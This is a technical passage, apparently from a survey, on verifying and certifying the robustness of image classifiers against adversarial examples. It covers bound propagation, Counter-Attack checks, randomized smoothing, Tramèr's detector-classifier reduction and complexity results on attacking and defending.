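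Another remedy is to use tighter limits. Bound propagation methods such as CROWN enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2 and ReLU(−t) is at most (1 − t)/2. These limits add up to 1, which proves a lead of at least 0.5 without splitting.

In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate from layer to layer. Tjeng and colleagues found that, even on small networks, the best lower bounds then available were less than half the true margin. With bounds that loose, an input with a true margin of 0.1 would get a bound below 0.05 and fail a check at a radius of 0.06.

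The best current tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition and settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on some of the image problems. In each, the tool must determine whether a network keeps its label throughout a small region around one image. The people who proposed each set of problems also chose the time limit for each problem. The time limit shown for VGG-16 is an average over 18 problems, whose limits total six hours.

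| Problems | Network parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, while the much smaller transformers use operations that are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers had removed most images with adversarial examples from that set, so a false proof could go unnoticed.

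Even 100 seconds on a graphics processor is a long time to wait for a per-input check. A network trained to make proofs easy would help, but such networks are much less accurate. One of the best, according to Ladner and colleagues, labels 57.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label correct throughout a radius of 8/255 for 35.49%. A defender who insists on proofs would give correct answers to about 35 images in 100, compared with about 74 for one who uses the leading adversarially trained network and accepts the risk that the attacks have missed an adversarial example.

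### Combining the searches

Marro and Lombardi note that a defender can combine heuristic attacks with bounding methods. The quickest order starts with the attack, since many fragile inputs need nothing more:

```
check(x):
    label = f(x)

    z = heuristic_attack(x, label, radius = ε)
    if z exists:                      # a different label is nearby
        return FLAG

    if lower_bound_on_margin(x) > ε:  # no different label is nearby
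        return label

    result = exact_search(x, label, radius = ε, time_limit = T)
    if result is "no such point":
        return label
    return FLAG                       # point found, or time ran out
```

The last line preserves the guarantee, because the system answers only when it has a proof. However, it raises a false alarm whenever the solver runs out of time on an input at which the model is locally robust. If the system instead returned the label after a timeout, it would flag fewer benign inputs, but an attacker could get a wrong answer accepted by finding an input that is too hard for the solver. With either rule, an attacker can waste the defender's computing time by sending many inputs that run the solver to its time limit.

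SuperSimple, the basic entry that failed on the hidden counterexamples, runs only the first two steps of this chain. It settled 46% of the problems in the main track, finding 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182 but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Finding a different label is usually the easier task, and most of the extra work goes into inputs where none exists. An operator whose model is robust on most honest inputs would have to prove that no different label exists most of the time.

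### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also produces a certificate for each input as it arrives, and it works for a network of any size or design. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, the system makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above one half, the majority label stays the same within an L2 distance of

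R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, this lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which remains above one half as long as d is smaller than R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, for example, R is 0.5.

The system can't observe p directly, so it calculates a lower limit from the sample, typically with a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. It abstains if this limit is one half or less. A defender can turn the method into a per-input check by also abstaining when R is no larger than the search radius. An attacker who moved an input by less than R then cannot have changed its majority label, by the same symmetry as before.

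The certificate applies to the majority label, which can differ from the label the model gives the original image. The model also has to work on noisy images, so it usually has to be trained on them, which lowers its accuracy. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so an attacker who can submit the same input thousands of times may eventually receive a false one, unless the system reuses its noise or limits repeated attempts.

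The usual sample is 100,000 noisy copies per input. A small sample cannot certify a large radius, because even if all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.001^(1/n). Certifying a radius of 2σ takes at least 301 copies, 3σ takes about 5,100, and 4σ takes about 218,000. More noise extends the radius without more copies, but makes the images harder to classify.

### The cost of one check

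The cost of a heuristic check is easy to estimate by counting forward passes, where one forward pass means running the model once on one input. Each step of projected gradient descent takes a forward pass to calculate the loss and a backward pass to calculate the gradient. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, each step costs three. A search with 50 steps and 10 random starting points then costs

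50 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 forward passes per input.

A service that could run the unchecked model on one chip would need about 1,500 chips to handle the same traffic with the check. The wait for each answer can grow by less, because the ten searches can run in parallel. If a forward pass takes a millisecond, this could cut the time for the check from 1.5 seconds to as little as 0.15 seconds. A search can also stop as soon as it finds a different label, so only inputs that pass need the full computation.

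Weaker searches need much less compute. The check that Chen and colleagues tested, with ten steps from a single starting point, takes about 30 forward passes. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 copies takes 100,000 passes, 67 times as many as the 1,500-pass search.

These figures change the earlier estimate of what a fallback costs. With the cost of the check included, the average per input is

c_total = c_model + c_check + a · c_fallback.

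In the earlier example, where a person reviews the 20% of inputs that the system flags, the average time rises from 201 units to 1 + 1,500 + 200 = 1,701. The search then takes more than seven times as long as the human review, although an hour of chip time is usually much cheaper than an hour of a reviewer's time. The ten-step search reduces the total to 231 units, most of it human review, but an attacker has a weaker search to get past.

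## Why a good detector implies a good classifier, and the reverse

Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. Defence B can also refuse inputs, and it has 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 if refusing an altered image counts as a success. A specialist would doubt A at once, because the best classifier of the time reached about 79% at that radius without extra training data. B is harder to judge, because detection is reputed to be easier and there was no standard detector for comparison. Yet the two claims are equivalent if computing time is unlimited, because anyone who has one defence can use it to build the other.

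Both constructions search within radius ε of the incoming input. They connect a classifier robust at radius ε with a detector robust at radius 2ε. (Tramèr writes these radii as ε/2 and ε.) A detector here is any classifier that may refuse to classify an input. Under the common scoring rule, a refusal counts as an error only on an unaltered image.

### From detector to classifier

Take a detector that is robust at radius 2ε on some share of images. The new classifier handles an incoming input x̂ as follows:

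1. It runs the detector and returns the label if the detector gives one.
2. If the detector refuses, it searches within ε of x̂ for a point that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, it picks a label at random.

Suppose the detector is robust at 2ε on an original image x with true label y, and an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within 2ε of x. If the detector refuses, an exact search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different accepted point x' first. But by the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

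d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε + ε = 2ε,

and the detector gives the correct label to every point it accepts that close to x. The classifier therefore returns y in either case. It is robust at ε on every image where the detector is robust at 2ε, and it loses no accuracy on unaltered images, since it copies the detector whenever the detector answers.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two of the bits, the receiver sees a mixed message such as 011 and knows that something went wrong. The receiver can correct it to the nearer valid message, here 111, but this is right only if noise flipped a single bit, so the code detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In general, a code that detects n errors can correct n/2, rounded down. The original image corresponds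 to the valid message, and the altered image to the noisy one.

### From classifier to detector

The second construction starts with a classifier that is robust at radius ε on some share of images and turns it into a detector by applying the per-input check with an exact search of radius ε. Chen and colleagues, who tested the check in practice, credit the idea to Laidlaw and Feizi as well as to Tramèr.

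Suppose the classifier gives the correct label y to every point within ε of x. The check then accepts the unaltered image and returns y. If an attacker moves x by up to 2ε to a point x̂ that the classifier labels wrongly, the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε of both. The midpoint therefore has label y, so the defender's search within ε of x̂ finds a label that differs from the one at x̂, and the check rejects x̂. If the classifier is robust at the search radius, the check therefore covers attacks of up to twice that radius.

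The false alarms described earlier lower the detector's accuracy on unaltered images to the classifier's robust accuracy. Turning a classifier into a detector and back into a classifier leaves its guaranteed radius unchanged.

The best search radius is half the attack radius. Suppose the attacker can move an image by 8/255 and the defender searches within s. The check accepts the unaltered image only if the image's margin is above s, and the margin must also be above 8/255 − s to keep the attacker from getting a wrong answer accepted. A search radius of 2/255 or 6/255 requires a margin above 6/255, while a search radius of 4/255 requires only a margin above 4/255. Chen and colleagues proved for two labels that, on some data, no detector of any kind can improve on this factor of two.

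Their experiment used a much smaller radius, about 1.4/255, to limit false alarms. At that radius, an image needs a margin of about 6.6/255 against attacks of 8/255, which helps explain why the check reduced the loss on CIFAR-10 only modestly.

Tramèr's measurements of robust accuracy for a 2021 classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues show how well the check could work on CIFAR-10 if the search were exact. The last column gives the share of images on which the system would answer correctly without an attack and would either answer correctly or refuse to answer under one.

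| Search radius (L∞) | Attack radius covered | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4/255 | 85% |
| 4/255 | 8/255 | 79% |
| 10/255 | 20/255 | 59% |
| 13/255 | 26/255 | 44% |

These shares are upper limits, because they come from a gradient attack that may have missed some adversarial examples.

### How this fits with Counter-Attack's guarantee

Marro and Lombardi's theorem about the same check covers attacks only up to the search radius, half the distance covered by the other result. But it holds for every input, including those where the model is not robust. Both results follow from a single inequality.

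Let m be the margin of the original input x, and suppose that an attacker reaches an input x̂ that has a different label and that the check accepts. Every point closer than m to x has the label of x, and every point within ε of x̂ has the label of x̂. These two regions cannot overlap, so under the L2 and L∞ distances the attacker must have moved the input by more than

m + ε.

If x lies almost on a boundary, m is close to zero and the bound is barely above the ε that Counter-Attack guarantees. If m is larger than ε, the attacker has to move by more than 2ε, as in Tramèr's proof. For example, with a search radius ε of 4/255, an image with a margin m of 6/255 is protected against all changes of up to 10/255.

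The two theorems also define success differently. When m is ε or less, the check rejects the original image even without an attack. Tramèr counts that as a failure, so the guarantee excludes these images. Marro and Lombardi count a failure only if an attacker can get the check to accept a label other than the model's own label on x.

### What the distance must satisfy

Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, meaning a distance that is zero only between identical inputs, is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The midpoint argument also needs an input halfway between the original and the altered one, which some metrics don't guarantee. Suppose distance is the number of changed pixels and the attacker may change one. Nobody can change half a pixel, so every classifier counts as robust at a radius of one half. A check with that search radius examines only the incoming image and never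 rejects it, so the attacker's one-pixel change gets through. If the attacker may change two pixels and the defender searches one, the proof works, because an image with only one of the two changes lies halfway between the original and the altered image.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a distance that comes from a norm, such as L2 or L∞. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explicitly requires a smaller set of changes that produces the attacker's full set when applied several times in a row.

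The proof in the other direction fails for adversarial patches. A patch attack changes one contiguous block of pixels by any amount, like a sticker on a road sign. Tramèr points out that the size of a patch doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker covers the top left corner of a picture, the detector rejects it, and the search for an accepted point changes a block at the bottom right. The result differs from the original in two separate blocks, which no single patch can do, so a detector that is robust to single patches may give it any label.

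Counter-Attack's guarantee still holds for patch attacks because it requires only symmetry. A second patch in the same place can restore the original pixels, so an exact search over all single patches will include the original picture. The factor of two can also hold for some patches. If the attacker's patch splits into two blocks that are each small enough for the defender's search, the picture with only one block altered can serve as the midpoint.

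### A test for published detectors

The first construction lets a reader assess a detector without attacking it, by comparing its claimed robust accuracy with that of the best known classifier at half the detector's radius. If the detector's accuracy is much higher, its inventors have either overestimated it or made a breakthrough in robust classification without mentioning it. Tramèr likens this to one of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a proof is mistaken, which is that the method seems to give a much stronger result that the author never discusses.

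Most papers on detectors do not report robust accuracy in the required form, so Tramèr worked out a limit from the figures they do give:

robust risk ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + ordinary error rate.

For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues mislabelled 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, flagged at most 20% of clean images as attacks, and missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 radius of 4.0. These error rates add up to 44%, which implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a radius of 2.0. The best classifier at that radius reached 10%. The sum may count the same image twice, so the implied accuracy could be higher.

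For example, the published results of a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues amount to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 2.9. The first construction then gives a classifier, however slow, with 75% robust accuracy at half that radius, 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that radius.

Tramèr analyzed 14 detectors in this way and found that 12 implied a better classifier than any then known. The paper describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them. Nine led by more than ten percentage points on at least one dataset, but the other three led by only two, four and seven points.

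These comparisons date from 2022, and classifiers have improved since. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy against the standard set of attacks was about 67% in early 2023, according to Chen and colleagues, and has risen to 75.28%, according to Bunzel. A similar gain at an L2 radius of 1.45 would close only a small part of the 45-point gap in the Miller case.

Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which were not designed to evade the detector. Tramèr treats such results as estimates of the worst case, although an inventor may have meant to claim only that the detector catches the attacks tested. Other inventors tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on handwritten digits, with an L2 radius of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different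 digit, so an attacker could often just replace the image with one of a different digit.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a detector works. A 2019 detector by Roth and colleagues passed because its implied robust accuracy of 66% at 8/255 was below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255. But Marro and Lombardi note that other researchers fooled it that same year. The per-input check of Chen and colleagues also passes, with about 57% at 8/255. There is better evidence that this figure is realistic, because they attacked the check with methods designed to get past it.

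Certified defences come with a proof for each image. Tramèr compared the best certified classifier, by Zhang and colleagues, with the best certified detector, by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and found that they matched closely.

| Detector's L∞ radius | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The agreement fits the idea that letting a classifier refuse inputs doubles the radius at which it can be robust and helps little otherwise, but the theorems don't require the agreement. Given unlimited time, a defender can certify any robust classifier by trying every point in the ball, so a certified detector that did much better than the best certified classifier would not be suspicious. With only two pairs of numbers, the agreement could also be due to chance.

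### Data and computation

Both constructions use a finished model and change only how it handles an input, so they need no extra training examples. If 50,000 images are enough for a robust detector, the same 50,000 are enough for the classifier built from it. But the classifier takes more computing time because it has to search a whole ball for an accepted point, which is generally infeasible for a neural network. The test of published claims therefore assumes that slow robust classifiers aren't much easier to build than fast ones. If they were, a detector could be as good as its inventors say without implying anything remarkable.

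Tramèr doubts that slowness helps much and thinks the shortage is one of data. The main theoretical support comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied inputs of d numbers that fall into two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label. They set the overlap between the clouds so that a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs. To withstand L∞ changes of up to r, a learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

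r² · √d,

whatever algorithm it uses and however long the algorithm runs. At a fixed radius, inputs with 100 times as many numbers need about ten times as many examples.

Limits of this kind also apply to detectors, at twice the radius. Tramèr's paper gives half the radius when it applies the same reasoning to a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but this does not follow from the theorem. In the two-cloud model, a detector that is robust at r needs about as many examples as a classifier that is robust at r/2. Since the number of examples scales with the square of the radius, a detector, which can refuse inputs, needs about a quarter as many as a classifier that is robust at r, but the number still grows with √d.

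The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the task. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all either −1 or +1, much like black-and-white digits. On these inputs, a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two values needs hardly any more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the view that data limits robust accuracy on photographs. An adversarially trained network classified the whole training set correctly under attack, so more computing time could not have improved its training score, but it achieved only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

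Later work complicates this, because computation can be used to make data. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% by training on 300 million images from generative models, using more than 10²¹ operations. But they used that computation during training, whereas the classifier in Tramèr's proof gets unlimited computing time only after training, when its detector is fixed. It is therefore presumably weaker than a classifier trained with unlimited computation.

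*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that clean each input or adjust the model at inference time, using 2 to 518 times the usual computation. None was significantly better than ordinary robust models, and four weakened the robust model they were meant to improve. One defence with a published robust accuracy of 79.2% turned out to have 66.6%, the same as the model without it. Another raised a network's robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7% with 176 times the computation, but adversarial training does much better. None of the nine performs an exhaustive search like the one in the proof, so these results show only that the feasible kinds of extra computation have helped little.

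However, robust classification can be hard because of limited computing time, even when there is enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner can find one from relatively few examples, though possibly only in exponential time. They also constructed a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but that no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can learn robustly. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, then built a task for which robust learning is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. An efficient detector could exist for such tasks without contradicting these results, since it would imply only a slow classifier.

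Tramèr replies that such tasks are unnatural. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must be robust on natural images. This is a good reason to think that a robust classifier for photographs can run quickly, but a weaker reason to think that a learning algorithm can find one quickly from the available images. The hardness results are about finding one.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the reduction has so far mainly served to cast doubt on detectors, but they use its classifier-to-detector step on batches of test inputs to reduce the training data that a guarantee requires.

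Another gap arises because robust risk counts every adversarial example that exists, even one that no attacker could find in practice. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier that attackers can often fool with unlimited computing time but rarely with limited time. A detector might likewise be secure only because the inputs it accepts and misclassifies are too hard to find. The first construction would then fail, because the classifier's exhaustive search could land on one of those inputs and return its wrong label. Such a detector therefore need not imply a robust classifier, even a slow one.

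## Why fooling the check can be harder than running it

Counter-Attack's guarantee does not cover attackers who can move an input by more than the search radius. Against them, it may be secure only because inputs that fool it are too hard to find. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding an input that fools an exact search can be a harder kind of problem than running the search. For a model that relies on robust training alone, however, they proved that the defender's problem can be harder than the attacker's.

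### "There exists" and "for all"

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with input size. An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer.

The class NP contains questions of the form "does there exist a y that passes this test?", where the test is efficient to run. The search inside Counter-Attack answers one such question, whether there is a point within ε of an image that the model labels differently. Finding such a point may take a long time, but checking one only requires running the model. The class coNP contains questions of the form "do all y pass this test?", such as whether a model is locally robust at an image.

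The class Σ2P (read "sigma-two-P") combines the two forms: is there an x such that, for every y, the pair passes an efficient test? For example, in a two-move game, the first player sets x to true or false, the second player then sets y, and the first player wins if a given formula comes out false. The first player can win if the formula is "x and y" by making x false, but loses if it is "x or y" because the second player can make y true.

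If each side has 100 variables, a player who claims to have a winning first move must rule out 2¹⁰⁰ replies. This makes the claim hard to check, unlike a proposed answer to an NP problem.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient program can translate every other problem in the class into it. An efficient algorithm for one complete problem would therefore solve the whole class.

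Each additional alternation between "there exists" and "for all" adds a level to the polynomial hierarchy. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that the level below does not. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) calls the alternative, a "collapse" of the hierarchy, unlikely. If the conjecture is right, even a computer that answered every NP question in a single step could not solve all Σ2P problems efficiently.

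The comparison between attackers and defenders depends on whether NP and Σ2P differ, which they do exactly when NP and coNP differ. NP ≠ coNP is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and both remained unproved in early December 2026. AI had just settled VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and Anthropic released a computer-checked proof in November. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and it does not imply P ≠ NP.

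### Attacking a network is NP-complete

The standard NP-complete problem is 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. Marro and Lombardi show that anyone who could always find adversarial examples efficiently could also solve 3SAT efficiently, by turning the formula into a ReLU network and attacking it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a version of this network simple enough to work through by hand.

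Take three variables and three clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c).

The network receives one number z per variable and does the following:

1. For each variable, it computes a "true" score of 2z − 1 and a "false" score of 1 − 2z, and limits both to the range from 0 to 1.
2. For each clause, it adds the scores of the three terms and caps the sum at 1.
3. It adds the three clause values and outputs label 1 if the total is above 2.5, and label 0 otherwise.

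ReLUs can do all the limiting, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) equals s limited to the range from 0 to 1.

| Input (a, b, c) | Clause values | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.8, 1, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and may change each number by up to 0.5, so each can take any value from 0 to 1. If all the inputs are 0 or 1, the total is the number of true clauses. Intermediate values never help, because rounding every number to 0 or 1 cannot lower the total. In the table, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) rounds to (0, 1, 0), and the total rises from 2.4 to 3.

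An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. This formula has three variables and so eight possible assignments, five of which are solutions. An attacker could try all eight, but a formula with 300 variables would have 2³⁰⁰ assignments, which is too many to try.

Marro and Lombardi use the same idea as Wurm, but with sharp steps instead of gradual scores. An attacker can prove success by showing the altered input, so the attack problem is also in NP and is therefore NP-complete. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete.

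### Robust training is one level higher

Someone who trains a robust model needs parameters θ that keep the label constant around an input. Marro and Lombardi ask this about a single input x:

Do there exist parameters θ that are valid and for which, for all x' within ε of x, f_θ(x') = f_θ(x)?

This question is Σ2P-complete. (In the main text, the condition reads "if θ is valid, then the model is robust", which any invalid θ would satisfy. The proof in the appendix requires θ to be valid and the model to be robust.)

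The proof turns the two-move game into a training problem. The first player's variables become the model's parameters, which are valid only if they are 0 or 1, and the second player's variables become its inputs. The model always labels the starting input 0, and it labels any other nearby input 1 if that input and the parameters make the formula true. It is therefore robust at the starting input if no choice of inputs makes the formula true. If the formula is "x and y", where x is the parameter and y is the input, the trainer can make the model robust by setting x to 0. If the formula is "x or y", neither value of x makes the model robust.

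Other fields show a similar pattern. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists robustness as one of three main settings where problems move from the first to the second level of an analogous hierarchy for formulas about real numbers.

The proof depends heavily on the restriction on valid parameters. Without it, a trainer could set every weight to zero and get a model that is perfectly robust but useless, because it labels all inputs alike. In practice an accuracy requirement rules this out, but the theorem doesn't include one. Marro's earlier thesis also covers training under a limit on the loss, which it lists as Σ2P-complete.

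Marro and Lombardi offer the theorem as an explanation for why attackers have broken so many defences. The theorem is consistent with that record, but Marro also lists simpler advantages that attackers have: they move last and can study the finished model, they need only one input that works, and they don't have to preserve the model's accuracy. Any of these could account for the broken defences even if the two problems were equally hard.

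### Fooling the check is also one level higher

Against Counter-Attack, a wrong label at a single point is not enough. The attacker has to solve this problem:

To fool the check, an attacker must find an input x' within ε' of x that f labels incorrectly and for which f(x'') = f(x') for every x'' within ε of x'.

The attacker first chooses x', and the defender's search then tries all the replies. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether the attacker can fool the check is Σ2P-complete when ε' is larger than ε. The proof is difficult because the attacker and defender choose from the same kind of inputs. They solve this by storing two truth values in each input number. The half of the range the number lies in gives the attacker's variable x, and the quarter within that half gives the defender's variable y.

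| Input value | x | y | Label for "x and y" | Label for "x or y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and ¼ | false | false | 0 | 0 |
| Between ¼ and ½ | false | true | 0 | 1 |
| Between ½ and ¾ | true | false | 0 | 1 |
| Between ¾ and 1 | true | true | 1 | 1 |

The label is always 1 at exactly ½. It is always 0 at ¼, at ¾, and at or beyond either end of the range.

The attacker starts at ½, where the label is 1, and may move by up to ½. Suppose the defender's search radius is 0.4. If the formula is "x and y", the attacker can move to 0. The defender searches from −0.4 to 0.4, finds only label 0 and returns the wrong answer. If the formula is "x or y", moving to 0 fails because the defender finds label 1 at 0.3 and flags the input. Moving to 1 also fails, because the defender finds label 1 at 0.9.

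The search radius has to be more than ¼ and less than ½. The defender can then reach both quarters of the attacker's chosen half, and so try both values of y, but cannot cross into the other half and change x. The special label at ½ keeps the attacker away from the middle, since a search from anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 would include it. With many input numbers, the attacker succeeds exactly when some choice of all the x variables makes the formula false for every choice of the y variables.

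| Defence | Defender's problem | Attacker's problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Find valid parameters that make the model robust at an input (Σ2P-complete) | Find a nearby input with a different label (NP-complete) | Defender's |
| Counter-Attack with an exact search | Find out whether a point within ε has a different label (NP-complete) | Find an input within ε' whose wrong label holds throughout radius ε (Σ2P-complete) | Attacker's |

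If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, even an attacker who could run the exact check instantly would have no efficient method that works in every case. Wurm makes the same argument about backdoors, which are patches of pixels that make a model give a chosen label to any image containing them. If the pixel values come from a finite set, deciding whether a backdoor exists is Σ2P-complete. Under the same assumption, a scanner that makes only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier therefore can't find every backdoor.

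### Which attackers and defenders the theorem covers

The defender's task in the table is training a model in the first row but running a check in the second. An unprotected model is easier to run than to attack, since running it takes polynomial time and attacking it is NP-complete. Adding Counter-Attack's exact check raises both running and attacking the model by one complexity level. Marro and Lombardi also prove that attacking a classifier is never more than one level above running it, so no defence can widen this gap.

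The defender still has to train a robust model to keep false alarms down, and that training is the Σ2P-complete problem the check was supposed to avoid.

The theorem no longer applies if the check uses a heuristic search. If the search is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, the model and the check together form a polynomial-time classifier. Marro and Lombardi's upper bound places attacks on such classifiers in NP, because the attacker can verify a candidate input by running the defender's search on it. A heuristic check, the version an operator could run on a large network, therefore loses the advantage in the second row.

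The defender may still have some practical advantage, because the attacker has to run the defender's search many times. If one check takes 1,500 forward passes, as in the earlier example, testing 1,000 candidates takes 1.5 million passes, or 25 minutes at a millisecond each. Marro calls a defence computationally robust if fooling it costs more than the attacker can gain. Twenty-five minutes of computing would not outweigh the gain from most worthwhile attacks, and Marro warns that an attack tailored to a defence's structure could need fewer trials.

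Marro and Lombardi concede that fooling the check should be easy in practice when the attack radius is much larger than the search radius. For example, an attacker who can change a picture of a cat without limit can replace it with an ordinary picture of a truck. They regard this as an extreme case, in which the operator has chosen the search radius badly or the altered inputs look very different from genuine ones. The theorem does not give a ratio between the two radii at which fooling the check stops being hard.

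### Honest inputs that the check would have rejected

The proof for L∞ distances is also limited because all its attacks start from an input that the check would flag even without an attack. That starting input has every number equal to ½ and has label 1. The input with every number equal to ¾ has label 0 and is at distance ¼, which is within the search radius.

This is consistent with Marro and Lombardi's definitions, under which an attack succeeds if the check accepts a wrong label, even if it would have rejected the original input. But an operator mostly cares about honest inputs that would have received an answer. For those, an attacker has to move the input by more than twice the search radius, and the proof's attack radius of ½ is always smaller than that. The proof therefore does not settle whether fooling the check is Σ2P-hard when the honest input would have passed.

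A second network in the same appendix, built by Marro and Lombardi for other distances, can close this gap. It assigns label 1 to an input if any of its numbers is ½, at most 0, or at least 1. Suppose the attack starts from the input whose numbers are all −¼, with a search radius of 0.2 and an attack radius of 1. The defender's search around this input covers only negative numbers, so it finds only label 1 and the check accepts the input. The attacker can still set each number to ¼ for "false" or ¾ for "true". From ¼, the defender's search runs from 0.05 to 0.45, which includes values in both quarters of the interval from 0 to ½ but excludes 0 and ½ themselves. The rest of the argument works as before, so fooling the check is Σ2P-hard for some honest inputs that pass, at an attack radius five times the search radius.

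The printed proof for distances such as L2 needs a small repair. It assumes that the defender can change every y variable at once, but under L2 many small changes add up. Suppose 100 numbers are all 0.29. Moving each of them below ¼ takes an L2 distance of more than 0.4, which is more than twice a search radius of 0.2. The problem is solved by choosing a search radius closer to ¼ as the number of inputs grows, because the attacker must then keep every number very close to ¼ or ¾.

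### Constructed networks and trained ones

Marro and Lombardi chose their networks to encode formulas and did not consider how likely training is to produce similar ones. The networks' labels change abruptly at exact values such as ½, and there is no obvious reason why a trained image classifier would behave like that. Two papers from 2026, neither of which cites Marro and Lombardi, help show how much such details matter.

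Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studied whether hard cases stay hard after small random changes to a network's weights. A little noise would make them easy if they depended on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian starts from 3SAT formulas in which either some assignment makes every clause true, or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The difference between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, fast enough to outweigh the combined effect of the noise.

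The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. For a formula with m clauses, the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 clauses, the smallest case in the proof. An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on average over the noise would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every NP problem, which most complexity theorists consider impossible.

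This answers one version of the objection, since the hardness does not depend on exact weights. But the noise is still added to a worst-case network, and Soltanalian makes no claim about networks trained on real data. The result also concerns verification, the problem that the defender's search has to solve, so it supports the claim that running an exact check is hard but not the claim that fooling one is harder.

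Wurm shows that a hardness proof can depend on the precision of the inputs. Marro and Lombardi assume that every input has a fixed number of bits, as digital images do, so their networks can switch labels between neighbouring values. When Wurm lets the pixels of a backdoor patch take any real value, the proof of Σ2P-hardness fails, because a value of exactly ½ makes both a variable and its negation false and the first player can avoid choosing between them. It is not known whether the real-valued problem is still Σ2P-hard.

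Wurm also leaves open how hard it is to determine whether a network is fragile at every input in a given region. If it isn't, the region contains at least one robust input, which is close to what someone attacking the check wants to find. The open question matters little for digital images, but it shows that the proof depends on how computers store inputs.

### Does the gap matter in practice?

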